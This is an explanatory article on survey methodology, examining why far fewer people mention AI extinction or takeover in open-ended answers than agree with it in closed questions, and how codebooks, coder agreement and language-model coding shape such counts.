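# How often people mention extinction or takeover when asked in their own words about AI risks

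## Open and closed survey questions and what each can show

In surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), few people bring up human extinction unprompted, but most say it concerns them when asked about it directly. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 6.7% of the people interviewed, all users of the company's chatbot Claude, raised existential risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of the American adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

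The two surveys also differ in almost every other way. Anthropic interviewed volunteers in 159 countries in December 2025. Quinnipiac polled adults in the United States and published its results on 30 September 2026, after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. Existential risk means a danger of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and Anthropic's category of that name also included worries about AI that people cannot control. The difference between 6.7 and 73 therefore has no clear meaning. But the form of the question would probably have produced a gap even if both organisations had surveyed the same people on the same day. Survey researchers have measured such gaps for decades.

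Respondents answer open questions in their own words and closed questions by choosing among given options or points on a scale. An unprompted mention is a theme that a respondent raises although the question did not name it. Prompted agreement is assent to, or concern about, a danger that the question names. Anthropic's 6.7% measures unprompted mentions, while Quinnipiac's 73% measures prompted agreement.

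Researchers have long disagreed about whether to use open or closed questions. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes a dispute over this between two divisions of the US Bureau of Intelligence in the 1940s. Paul Lazarsfeld, who mediated, judged that both forms produced equally good data and that open questions were not worth their extra cost. Closed questions have dominated ever since. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, attributes this to the expense of processing free answers, since nobody had shown that open questions measured opinion badly.

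### What a respondent has to do

Krosnick divides answering a survey question into four steps. Respondents work out what the question means, search their memory for anything relevant, combine what they find into a single judgment, and match that judgment to one of the options. A closed question makes the memory search much easier. When Quinnipiac asks people about AI systems threatening human survival, the question already mentions the idea, so they only have to recognise it, judge how much it bothers them and pick one of four levels of concern.

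An open question demands much more of respondents than a closed one, because they have to recall dangers without a list, choose which to mention and put them into words. A belief can go unreported at any of these steps. Someone who believes AI could end humanity may not think of it while answering. They may think of it but leave it out because it sounds far-fetched, or because they have already typed two other worries and want to finish. Or they may write "it's scary", which is too vague for a researcher to count as a mention of any particular risk. Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data*, list this effort among the method's drawbacks. More people skip open questions than closed ones, those who skip may differ from those who answer, and answers typed on a phone tend to be shorter and less thoughtful.

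Open questions are best at measuring salience, which is how readily a matter comes to mind without a reminder. As Haaland and colleagues point out, respondents see no options that could draw their attention to one topic or another, although any question, open or closed, makes them think about its own subject. Salience differs from importance, since a person can consider a danger grave and seldom think of it, but the two overlap. Geer tested in an experiment whether open answers reflect the concerns that matter to respondents, and on balance they did. Extending that result from ordinary political issues to something as unusual as human extinction is a further inference.

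Answers to closed questions can be distorted by acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a test of this by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who used two opposite statements about crime. One was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, and the other was the reverse. If wording made no difference, the share who agreed with the first would equal the share who disagreed with the second. But 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second.

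Krosnick puts the average effect at about ten percentage points, based on dozens of such tests. Krosnick favours the explanation that people look for reasons to agree before they look for reasons to disagree, and those who are tired or uninterested stop early. The estimate does not apply directly to the Quinnipiac poll, which asked how concerned people were, not whether they agreed. Even if it did, more than 60% of Americans would still count as concerned.

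### The same question asked both ways

The clearest evidence on question form comes from split-sample experiments. Researchers give comparable groups of respondents different versions of one question, so any large difference in the answers must come from the version. In 1979, Schuman and Presser published several of these experiments comparing open and closed forms.

In one experiment, researchers asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some respondents answered in their own words. Others got a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Of those given the card, 59.1% chose accomplishment and 17.2% chose advancement. Of those who answered in their own words, 21.3% gave an answer that fitted accomplishment and 1.8% gave one that fitted advancement. In both groups,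 about 12% preferred high income and about 7% preferred job security.

The card also left out nearly 60% of the answers people gave to the open question, including pleasant work (15.4%), good conditions (14.9%) and simply a job they liked (17.0%). Even so, all but 1% of the people who saw the card chose one of its five options.

Schuman and Presser tested whether the card was just a bad one by rebuilding the list from answers people had volunteered and running the comparison twice more. The new options still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the shares for the options common to both forms still differed. When they asked about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list, while 4.6% gave that answer without one. That gap is proportionally wider than the one between the Quinnipiac and Anthropic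 results, and it came from the form of the question alone.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* shows how listing possible answers can change a poll's results. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy; when they read out none, 35% named it. Voters who heard the list were free to give an answer outside those five issues, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who heard no list. Krosnick also reports that people rarely volunteer an answer that is missing from a list, even when it would suit them best.

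A specific option can attract more people than the broader one that contains it. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose it. A pollster who names one vivid danger may similarly get more agreement than one who mentions risks in general.

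The size of the effect varies widely. In the jobs experiment, the list barely changed the share who chose pay, nearly tripled the share who chose accomplishment, and multiplied the share who chose advancement more than nine times. So no fixed factor can convert an open percentage into a closed one, for jobs or for AI. Part of the gap also arises after the interview, when researchers sort the answers. Someone who wrote that they wanted to like their job might well have ticked accomplishment had they seen it. Similarly, someone who writes that AI will "get out of hand" might readily tell Quinnipiac that it could threaten human survival.

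This evidence doesn't settle whether open or closed questions give truer answers. Kalton and Schuman note that opinions can't be checked against an outside record, so researchers who find a difference between two versions of a question can rarely tell which to trust. Schuman and Presser thought that well-made closed questions were sometimes more valid. They also found that the form of a question could change comparisons between groups. Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when choosing from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. Krosnick is more favorable to open questions and cites studies that found them more reliable and more valid, although the two studies named date from 1923 and 1932.

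### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers an explanation for results like these. When interviewers asked the same people the same question six months apart, only about half gave the same answer, although most opinion researchers had assumed that people hold settled attitudes that a survey simply records.

In Zaller and Feldman's account, most people hold considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other, on both sides. When asked a question, they average over the considerations that are salient at that moment. Which ones are salient depends partly on chance, but anything the person has thought about recently is more likely to be, including whatever the interviewer has just brought up.

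One respondent, a teacher, argued in May for more government spending because the country faced a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman also cite a Cold War experiment that deliberately changed which considerations people had in mind. When Americans were asked whether communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States, 37% said yes, compared with 73% of those who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

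A 1987 survey that reached 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June provided a more direct test of the theory. Right after some respondents answered a closed question on policy, interviewers asked what had gone through their minds. Interviewers had the others stop and talk about the issue before answering. Signs of ambivalence appeared in 36% to 48% of the first group, depending on the issue, and in roughly three quarters of the second. People evidently have more thoughts on a subject than they use in a quick reply.

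In the first group, the remarks closely matched the answers, with correlations around 0.7, but those respondents had already answered and may have picked remarks to fit, which weakens the evidence. Among people who talked first, the correlations were nearer 0.4. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that difference to errors in recording the closed answers.

Applied to AI, the theory helps explain the two figures at the start. A person's stock might include a layoff at work, a chatbot's wrong answer, a film about machines and a scientist's warning about extinction. In an open interview, the layoff or the wrong answer will often come up first because it is recent and familiar. Quinnipiac's wording brings the scientist's warning to mind first. The same person could leave extinction out of the interview, express concern about it in the poll, and be sincere both times.

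Question order matters for the same reason. Pew generally places open questions on national problems near the beginning of a survey, because people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from them. If an interviewer asks about AI and extinction before asking respondents to describe their worries in their own words, a mention of extinction is hardly unprompted.

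Zaller later described several kinds of opinion that the theory does not cover, including those of issue publics, groups of people who care strongly about one particular issue. People who are consistently preoccupied with extinction by AI would presumably mention it under either form of question, so the large differences between the two forms should come from everyone else.

### Two open questions about AI and extinction

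Open questions also steer people's answers. Schuman and Presser warned, in a passage that appears in Effortmark's *Book review*, that the wording of an open question can limit the answers in ways its author never intended. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. According to ScienceBlog, its data included a 2009 internet poll of 906 adults. In response to an open question about the most important problem facing the country today, about 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named the environment or global warming. Global warming and the environment came top when another open question asked about the most serious problem for the world if nobody did anything to stop it.

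Research on AI and extinction relies on two quite different open questions. The AI-worry question asks what is worrying or risky about AI, and researchers check whether people mention extinction. Anthropic's interview question, about ways of developing AI that would go against the user's hopes or values, is similar. The extinction-cause question asks what could cause human extinction, and researchers check whether people mention AI. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of the danger, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. It counts those who mention AI or something close to it, such as robots.

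Pollsters have also asked the extinction-cause question in closed form. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes YouGov polling that asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes from a list. In 2023, about 17% picked AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. Those respondents saw AI on the list, so the 17% is not a count of unprompted mentions either.

Percentages from the two open questions are not interchangeable, because a person can easily be counted in one and not the other. Someone who thinks extinction this century very unlikely, but has three lines to fill, might write "AI" after nuclear war and a pandemic. The Observatory would count that person even if AI did not worry them at all. Someone else might dread an AI takeover but leave AI off the list because they think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more probable. That person would very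 likely mention takeover if a researcher asked what worried them about AI.

When people are asked what worries them about AI, extinction has to come to mind before lost jobs, false information and invasions of privacy, whereas when they are asked what could cause extinction, AI has to come to mind before nuclear weapons and asteroids. A nuclear crisis in the news could therefore push AI off many people's lists of extinction causes without changing anyone's view of AI. Similarly, a wave of layoffs could push extinction off their lists of AI worries without changing their views on extinction. The number of answers also matters. The Observatory asks everyone for three causes, while Anthropic's interviewees could stop at one worry or have none, and about 11% had none.

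## What people say worries them about AI

When researchers ask people what worries them about AI, most answers are about what AI already does or what people do with it. Respondents write that it makes people lazy, makes fakes hard to spot, takes jobs, helps criminals and is moving too fast for anyone to control. Some write that AI will take over, but in the two largest recent studies, fewer than one in ten of the people who were asked an open question mentioned takeover or existential risk. All of these answers predate the warnings of September 2026, and people might answer differently now.

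### Three surveys from 2025

Only one of the three recent surveys is nationally representative. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 American adults conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025. The pollster took respondents from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Asked to rate the risks of AI for society, 57% called them high or very high.

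Pew Research Center (2025) asked about half of the people who rated the risks as high to give the "main reason" for their rating in their own words. The results are based on 1,515 people, and coders could place an answer in more than one category. Pew didn't ask people who rated the risks as medium or weren't sure, and too few people rated them as low to analyze their reasons. Pew published the survey's full wording and results.

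Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages. Claude conducted the interviews, following a fixed list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. It first asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and only then whether AI's development could take a course "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude also sorted the answers. People raised 2.3 separate concerns on average, and the figures count all of them.

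Of these interviewees, 67% viewed AI positively. More of them complained that AI was too restricted (11.7%) than raised existential risk (6.7%), which would be surprising in a sample of the general public. Being interviewed by a company's own chatbot may also have made some people more polite about AI, or more alert to the faults of chatbots.

The third survey, reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), is smaller. It covered 960 Americans, recruited in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants said whether they had a positive or negative opinion of the impact of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and then explained why. Among them, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in general. About 43% of the explanations contained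 only praise.

The table shows the percentage of people who named each theme. A dash means the study's main results give no separate figure.

| Theme | Pew Research Center | Anthropic | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker skills and thinking | 27 (includes weaker human connections) | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| False or unreliable information | 18 | 26.7 (unreliability), 13.6 (misinformation) | – |
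| Jobs | 9 | 22.3 (includes the wider economy) | 12.8 |
| Harmful use by people | 11 | 13.0 | – |
| Control over AI | 17 (includes 9 for "AI taking over") | 21.9 (autonomy and agency) | – |
| Existential risk | no category | 6.7 | – |
| Environment | 2 | 4 | 11.6 |

The columns don't share a scale. The first gives the main reason named by people who already considered AI risky. The second counts everything people mentioned in long interviews, and the third includes people who had nothing bad to say about AI. Readers can still compare the order of the themes within each column, with some care.

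### Skills, false information, jobs and misuse

In the national survey, the most common complaint among people who explained a high risk rating was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think, which 22% mentioned. Fewer mentioned education, art, creativity or the loss of human contact. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a woman in her thirties who believed that people form their character by overcoming hardships, and a teacher who feared for children's curiosity and problem-solving. The same theme was also the most common reason, at 32%, in a separate group who rated the benefits of AI as low.

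Of the Claude users interviewed who worried about people losing the ability to think for themselves, 46% had seen it happen. One person in South Korea had earned excellent grades by memorising what AI produced, without learning the material. According to Anthropic, educators were two and a half to three times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen this happen, presumably in their students.

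Far fewer people expressed even this worry, the most common one in the American survey, in open answers than in closed ones. When the survey asked directly about AI making people worse at doing things on their own, 82% were at least somewhat concerned. Only 27% brought up lost abilities or connections in their own words, and those were people who already rated the risks high. So extinction is not the only worry that far more people agree with when prompted than mention unprompted.

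Both the general public and heavy users worry about false information, but the public worries more about deception and heavy users more about AI's own mistakes. In the national survey, 11% of Americans wrote that it was hard to tell what was real and 6% that AI promotes misinformation, while just 3% mentioned AI's own mistakes. Among Claude users, such mistakes were the most common concern, at 26.7%, in a category that includes invented facts, fake citations and the work of checking everything. An employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince the AI that it was wrong. Of the people who discussed unreliability, 79% had experienced it themselves, though for many it was not the main concern.

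Jobs were the second most common worry among Claude users, and concern about jobs and the economy predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern did. About 18% of interviewees discussed economic displacement as a harm, but only 4% had experienced or observed it, and 14% expected it. One out-of-work American recalled cars replacing horses and said people now feared that they were the horses. People do volunteer dangers that haven't reached them yet, so the fact that extinction lies in the future can't by itself explain why so few mention it.

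People who fear misuse worry about what other people will do with AI. The 11% of Americans who gave this as their reason wrote about scams, hacking and other crime. A man in his forties pointed out that criminals could fake someone's face and voice, and that innocent people could be framed. Anthropic used a broader category, which runs from fraud to autonomous weapons and bioweapons. Some of the 13% in it may well have been thinking of people using AI to cause mass death. A further 13.1% worried about surveillance and privacy, including control by authoritarian governments.

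Laypeople mostly worry about how AI affects its users, the information it gives them, their livelihoods, and its misuse by people with bad intentions, none of which requires AI to have aims of its own.

### How the questions steered the answers

Earlier questions in the national survey partly shaped the ranking. In the order Pew Research Center lists the questions, respondents had already said how important it was to be able to tell AI-made pictures and text from human work, how much control they had over the use of AI in their lives, and how concerned they were about people losing the ability to do things for themselves. The three most common themes in the open answers were lost abilities, false information and control. No earlier question on the list mentioned jobs, crime, takeover or extinction.

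Many people would have written about laziness anyway, since people in the other two samples raised it without that reminder. But the order probably led more people to mention the top three themes. It may also partly explain why only 9% named job losses, while Claude users put jobs near the top.

The word "environment" may have had a similar effect in the study by Li and colleagues, which asked about the impact of generative AI "on you, people around you, society, and the environment". In that study, 11.6% of participants mentioned environmental harm, several times the share in either of the other surveys. The researchers suggest that media coverage may have made people more aware of the problem. The question's wording is a simpler explanation, but the three samples differ in too many ways to confirm or rule out either one.

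People in the same study left out many risks when the question was broad. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about Waso, a fictional chatbot, and described what might go wrong or what might follow from a failure. People who imagined asking Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy thought of bodily injury, while those who imagined preparing a trivia quiz thought of wasted time and false beliefs. Across the scenarios, participants named legal trouble, punishment at school, lost money and damaged reputations, few of which they had mentioned when explaining their general opinion of AI.

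None of the 12 kinds of failure that the researchers built into the scenarios involved AI escaping human control, so it is unclear whether a scenario that did would also have made people think of extinction.

Anthropic asked about hopes before worries, which pulled answers towards the personal. Someone who has just described how AI could free their evenings for their children will naturally go on to mention what could prevent that, such as errors that take all evening to check. Human extinction is less likely to come up in a conversation about leaving work on time. The company acknowledges that this order may have kept people's minds on the positive, and that some may have put less effort into the later questions.

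### Differences between regions

Unreliability, jobs and autonomy were the top concerns among Claude users in almost every region, but other concerns varied more. People in North America and Oceania were more likely than average to worry about gaps in AI governance (18% and 19%, compared with 15% worldwide). Western Europeans were especially likely to mention surveillance and privacy (17%). In East Asia, only 7% mentioned surveillance, while 18% feared a decline in thinking skills and 13% a loss of meaning.

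Interviewees in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America tended to raise fewer concerns. Their concerns leaned towards unreliability and jobs, and away from what Anthropic calls more abstract matters, such as governance, misinformation and existential risk. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because its users include early adopters, who tend to be enthusiasts, and because AI has spread more slowly into daily work in poorer regions, where people also have more immediate economic troubles.

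The worldwide share who mentioned existential risk, 6.7%, would presumably have been lower if the Claude users interviewed had been spread across the world in proportion to population. Roughly 23,000 of them lived in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, compared with about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

### What Germans recalled before ChatGPT

In an older German study, *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022) asked a more neutral question. They wanted to know which AI issues were on people's minds at all, so they avoided asking about problems. In 15 surveys between May 2020 and April 2021, they asked 14,988 adults with internet access which AI issues had recently "been of most concern to you personally". Respondents could type up to three answers or say that no issue had concerned them.

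Just over half (51.4%) said that none had. Another 41.5% named at least one, mostly uses of the technology. Self-driving cars and other transport came up 2,087 times, or about one mention for every three people who named anything. Medicine followed with 997 mentions and smart homes with 587. Effects on the workplace, including job losses, had 456.

People mentioned control, meaning whether AI can be controlled or needs to be, 262 times, more often than surveillance (185) or manipulation (93). About 4% of the people who named an issue mentioned it, which is less than 2% of the whole sample. The codebook had around 50 categories, but none for extinction or takeover.

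These figures don't measure worry the way the later ones do. Someone who typed "autonomous driving" may have been looking forward to it, and Kieslich and colleagues concede that their categories couldn't distinguish that from worry. Earlier studies, including one in eight countries, had used open questions mainly to test what people knew about AI. Respondents associated it above all with robots and computers.

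Germany also provides an early example of the gap between open and closed questions about AI. In a closed survey from 2020, Germans saw loss of control and unclear accountability as major ethical challenges. In the open answers, accountability came up 39 times among nearly 15,000 people. As with lost skills in the United States, people readily recognised the danger in a list but hardly ever brought it up themselves.

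A few people raised an ethical issue, a group of categories that included control. They scored 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale of intention to avoid AI than others who had named something, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, interest in AI and other differences. They were also slightly more willing to speak up in public discussions. Neither difference is large, and both concern what people said they would do, but they fit the idea that an unprompted mention reflects somewhat stronger feeling.

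### Control, takeover and extinction

In Pew Research Center's full results, the 17% of Americans who cited control as a reason for their high risk rating include 9% under "AI taking over" and 8% under "No control over AI". Extinction has no category of its own, so any answer that AI would kill everyone must be counted under another category, perhaps "AI taking over", or among the 6% marked "Other".

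Among Americans who consider AI risky, 9% gave takeover as a reason, the same share as job loss. Misuse was slightly more common at 11%, but Kennedy and colleagues give a margin of error of about three percentage points for groups of roughly this size. Fear of a takeover is therefore a minority view in this group, though not a fringe one. Those who mentioned it make up about 5% of all adults, although some people who weren't asked the question might have mentioned it too. The people who explained why they rated AI's benefits low had less reason to think about danger, and 4% of them mentioned AI taking over.

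Much of what people write about control concerns regulation and human autonomy rather than rogue machines. One man in his sixties wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." Claude users who worried about autonomy and agency (21.9%) spoke of AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and having AI forced on them. A student in Japan felt that even the opinion they had just given the interviewer was not really their own. Another 14.7% of users wanted better laws or clearer liability.

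About 5,400 people, or 6.7%, raised existential risk. Some used terms from AI safety research such as "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. An American software engineer said, "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." Existential risk came last of the 13 main concerns, but ahead of several that get a lot of public attention, including bias and discrimination (5% of people), copyright and data rights (4%), and harm to children and other vulnerable groups (3%). Because most people raised more than one worry, existential risk made up only about 3% of all the concerns that Anthropic counted.

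In their codebook for risks, Li and colleagues put extinction under "Loss of life", together with suicide and accidental death, so a count of that category could not show how many people had extinction in mind. Everyday wording can also be misread. The American teacher who feared for children's curiosity wrote of human traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us", and Pew Research Center presents the answer as an example of concern about lost abilities. A coder who went by the words "taking over" alone could have grouped it with answers about robots taking over.

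## How coders separate extinction, takeover and loss of control

Before a pollster can report that 9% of people gave an AI takeover as their reason, someone has to read each answer and decide what it is about, which researchers call coding. They write a codebook that lists the categories and the rules for what belongs in each, then assign every answer to one or more categories and count the answers in each. Most readers would agree on whether an answer is about lost jobs, but extinction, takeover and loss of control are harder to tell apart because people often mention them in a few words, an idiom or the name of a film.

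The three ideas also overlap. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or restrain AI, whether or not anyone dies. In a takeover, AI systems gain power over humanity against its will, so people have lost control but may survive. Extinction could follow a takeover or happen without one, for example if terrorists used AI to design a virus.

### Drafting the codebook

Coders often build their categories from the answers. In the German study of AI issues, Kieslich and colleagues began building theirs after the fourth of 15 surveys. Two coders and one of the researchers each coded the same random sample of answers, then discussed the results. They repeated this with new samples until no answer needed a new category, ending with 49 categories in four groups. For ethical issues, they started from a published list of principles found in AI guidelines and added surveillance and manipulation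 because respondents kept mentioning them.

With this method, a theme gets its own category only if enough people in the early samples mention it. That may be why the German codebook had no category for extinction. Coders would have put any answer that mentioned extinction under a related category such as control, where later readers cannot identify it.

Coders also need a rule for answers that fit two categories. Kieslich and colleagues chose whichever category described AI in more detail or carried the emphasis, so "job loss due to automation" counted as job loss. Under a rule like that, "we'll lose control and it will kill us all" counts as either loss of control or extinction, but not both.

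### Checking whether coders agree

Two coders can apply the same codebook to the same answer and disagree, so researchers usually have them code a sample independently and compare their decisions. The percentage of matching decisions overstates how reliable the coding is when a theme is rare. If 10 answers in 100 mention a takeover, a coder who never marks that theme will still agree on 90 answers with a coder who marks all 10 correctly.

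Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each ticked the box at random but at the same rate as in the actual coding. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

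Suppose two coders read 100 answers and mark those that mention a takeover. Both mark the same 6 answers, each marks 4 more that the other does not, and both leave the remaining 86 unmarked. They agree on 92 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.92. Each coder marked 10% of the answers, so by chance both would mark 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave 81% unmarked (0.9 × 0.9), which makes $p_e$ 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.10 divided by 0.18, or about 0.56, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.92. If one of the coders had marked no answers at all, kappa would be exactly 0.

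Both coders in this example would report that 10% of people mentioned a takeover, even though they agreed on only 6 of the 14 answers that either of them marked. Matching totals are weak evidence that coders understand the category the same way.

Kieslich and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also corrects for chance. Their two coders reached 0.82 on a sample of 150 answers, which the researchers rate as good. But that score covers every category in the codebook. Only 262 of about 9,300 answers were about control, so a random 150 would include about four. A good overall score is very weak evidence that coders agree on a category that rare, and the same would apply to extinction in most surveys about AI.

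### Sorting by language model

Many researchers now use language models to read survey answers, as Anthropic did with Claude, because reading thousands of them by hand is slow and expensive. For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the American online polling company Civiqs used AI to help sort 4,565 answers to the question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" Its staff reviewed the results.

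*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes one way to code survey answers with AI models. The researchers gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the survey question, the full codebook with its rules and examples, and one student's answer at a time. A program then checked that each result followed the codebook's rules, for instance that a model had not combined a code that must be used alone with any other code.

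All three models chose the same codes for 445 of 756 answers, or 58.9%. This is a strict test, since an answer could have several codes and a single extra one counted as a disagreement. The researchers stress that agreement between models shows only that the sorting is reliable, not that it matches human judgment, since all three could misread the same idiom.

Comparisons of language models with human coders have had mixed results. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested language models on Germans' answers about why they take part in surveys. Without extra training, the models were not necessarily better than other computational methods, and their results could differ greatly from human coding. Part of the problem may have been non-answers such as "xxx", which the human coders had counted as giving no reason.

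The same paper contrasts this with work by Mellon and colleagues (2024), in which models used a codebook of more than 50 categories to code British answers about the country's most important problem. The models did much better than older machine-learning methods. The German study suggests that the results differ because of the topic and possibly the language. Worries about AI are also widely discussed, so models may code them well too, but neither study tested whether a model can tell an answer about takeover from one about weak regulation. Newer models may well do better at both tasks.

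Even a fairly accurate model can overcount a rare theme. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers mention extinction, and a model classifies 95% of answers correctly, whether or not they mention it. It will correctly flag about 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. The published figure would be 9.5%, nearly twice the true 5%, and half of the flagged answers would not mention extinction.

Human checks can catch this if they are large enough. In a 2025 Anthropic study of conversations with Claude, three people labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then independently labelled 100 to compare with Claude's labels. That is a reasonable test for common categories, but if a category appears in 6.7% of interviews, a random 100 would include only about seven examples. Checkers would do better to read a large share of the interviews the model flagged and a sample of those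 it didn't.

As *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* points out, companies change and withdraw their models, so a pollster who repeats a survey may be unable to sort next year's answers with the model that sorted this year's. A rise in recorded mentions of extinction could then come from the change of model rather than from a change in the answers. Sorting the old answers again with the new model would show whether it did.

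### Where one category ends and the next begins

A man in his sixties told Pew that society would be too slow to regulate and control AI, and predicted upheaval for "every member of our society". Kennedy and colleagues use his answer to illustrate concern over people's ability to control AI. It would also fit Civiqs' category "Lack of Control and Regulation". Anthropic has a separate governance category for missing laws and unclear liability, and his answer would most naturally go there. The same worry would therefore count as a concern about control in two surveys and probably not in the third.

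He does fear that people will fail to restrain AI, so his answer meets a broad definition of loss of control. But he describes a political failure, which could happen without an AI system resisting its makers or wanting anything.

Anthropic's distinction between existential risk and autonomy and agency is hard to apply. It defines existential risk as concern about AI "becoming uncontrollable, superintelligent, misaligned with humanity, or posing extinction risk", while its category for autonomy and agency includes AI that makes decisions without oversight. An answer saying that AI will make decisions nobody can overrule could fit either. Claude could have assigned both codes to the same interview, but a small change in how it read such answers could noticeably change the 6.7% figure for existential risk.

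Civiqs usefully separates people's failure to supervise AI (12%) from "AI Becoming Autonomous/Terminator Scenario" (8%), but the second category still combines different outcomes. One respondent predicted that within 10 to 15 years AI might become autonomous and "work outside the parameters of its makers", which describes loss of control but not takeover or extinction. Another described all three, expecting a superintelligence that people could not control and would have to serve, "or it will get rid of us".

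The shortest answers are the hardest to code. "It will take over" most naturally means that AI will gain power, so a coder can reasonably count it as takeover. It shouldn't count as extinction, because the respondent hasn't said that anyone will die. If the respondent says "it will take over our jobs", the answer belongs under employment.

The answer "Terminator" is harder to code. In the films, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity, and its machines hunt the survivors. The plot involves loss of control, an attempted takeover and an attempted extinction, and a one-word answer doesn't show which of these the respondent had in mind, or whether they were joking. Civiqs reports that a large number of people mentioned *Terminator*, Skynet or similar stories, so coders can't dismiss such answers as oddities. Takeover seems the safest category, because nearly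 everyone knows that the story is about machines fighting humans for power.

The answer "It will get out of hand" is vaguer than one that mentions extinction or takeover. The respondent may mean that machines will stop obeying, or that scams will multiply and nobody will do anything about them. A coder can count it as loss of control in a broad sense, but would have to guess to code it as anything more specific.

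### Ten answers under three codebooks

Coding ten invented answers with three codebooks shows how much these decisions matter. The narrow codebook counts only answers that mention AI could lead to everyone's death. The middle one also counts takeover, and the wide one adds any other loss of control.

| Invented answer | Narrow: extinction only | Middle: extinction or takeover | Wide: any loss of control as well |
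|---|---|---|---|
| "It could wipe us all out." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Terrorists will use it to make a virus that kills everyone." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It will take over." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Terminator." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "It will get out of hand." | No | No | Yes |
| "Nobody will be able to switch it off." | No | No | Yes |
| "The law can't keep up with it." | No | No | Yes |
| "It's taking over all the jobs." | No | No | No |
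| "I can't tell what's real any more." | No | No | No |
| "It makes kids lazy." | No | No | No |
| **Share counted** | **20%** | **40%** | **70%** |

The ten answers are the same in every column, but the share counted rises from 20% in the narrow count to 70% in the wide one. Judgments about single answers also change the counts. A coder who thinks AI itself must do the killing would drop the answer about terrorists, which lowers the narrow count to 10%. A coder who counts "Terminator" as extinction, because Skynet tries to wipe out humanity in the films, might raise the narrow count from 20% to 30%. The wide count falls to 60% if a coder treats the answer about the law as a complaint about politicians.

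Real samples contain far fewer answers of this kind, so the percentages in the table are much too high for any actual population. But the rise from one codebook to the next is realistic. In Pew Research Center's full results, "AI taking over" accounts for 9% and all concerns over human control for 17%. In the Civiqs survey, adding lack of control and regulation to the *Terminator* category raises the share from 8% to 20%. Both differences exceed Pew's sampling error of about three points.

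Even with more than 80,000 interviews, Anthropic's count of people troubled by unreliable AI depended heavily on the definition. Claude put 26.7% of answers to the question about worries under unreliability. When it searched whole interviews, it found substantial discussion of how unreliability gets in the way of good decisions in 37% of them.

Pew, Civiqs and Anthropic don't publish a count that matches the narrow codebook. Each of their closest categories combines extinction with takeover, uncontrollable AI or both. The share of people who explicitly say AI could end humanity is therefore probably lower than the 7% to 9% in these categories, but the published figures can't show by how much.

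### One worry or several

Civiqs put each person in one category, based on the concern they expressed most strongly, so its percentages add up to 100. Someone who wrote two sentences about scams and added that AI might take over one day would probably count only under misuse. Allowing only one code per person usually lowers a theme's count and can never raise it. The count may fall less for extinction than for milder worries, because few concerns are stronger than "it will get rid of us."

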